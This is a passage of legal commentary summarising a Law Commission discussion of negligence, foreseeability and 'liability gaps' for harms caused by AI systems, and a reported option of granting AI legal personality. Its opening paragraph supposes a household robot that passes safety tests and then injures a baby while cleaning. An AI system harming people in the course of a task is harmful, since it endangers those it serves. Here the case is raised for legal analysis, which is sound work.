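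A developer can be negligent without having foreseen any harm. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes a huge number of safety tests and then injures a baby while cleaning. A court could still find the injury reasonably foreseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable in negligence law, and nobody has to predict exactly how the injury will happen. The makers would avoid liability if they had taken all reasonable precautions. The Law Commission is concerned that by this standard every harm from an unpredictable system might count as foreseeable, since people expect such systems to do unexpected things.

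There may therefore be harms for which no one is liable. The Law Commission calls these "liability gaps", but points out that the law already leaves some harms without a wrongdoer, so a gap is not always a flaw in the law. Making AI systems legal persons could fill some of these gaps. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that, according to the Commission, the law would then need some way to punish a system that committed a crime. The law would also need a way to decide what the system had foreseen, because a prosecutor who had to prove the system's knowledge could no longer rely on what an employee knew.
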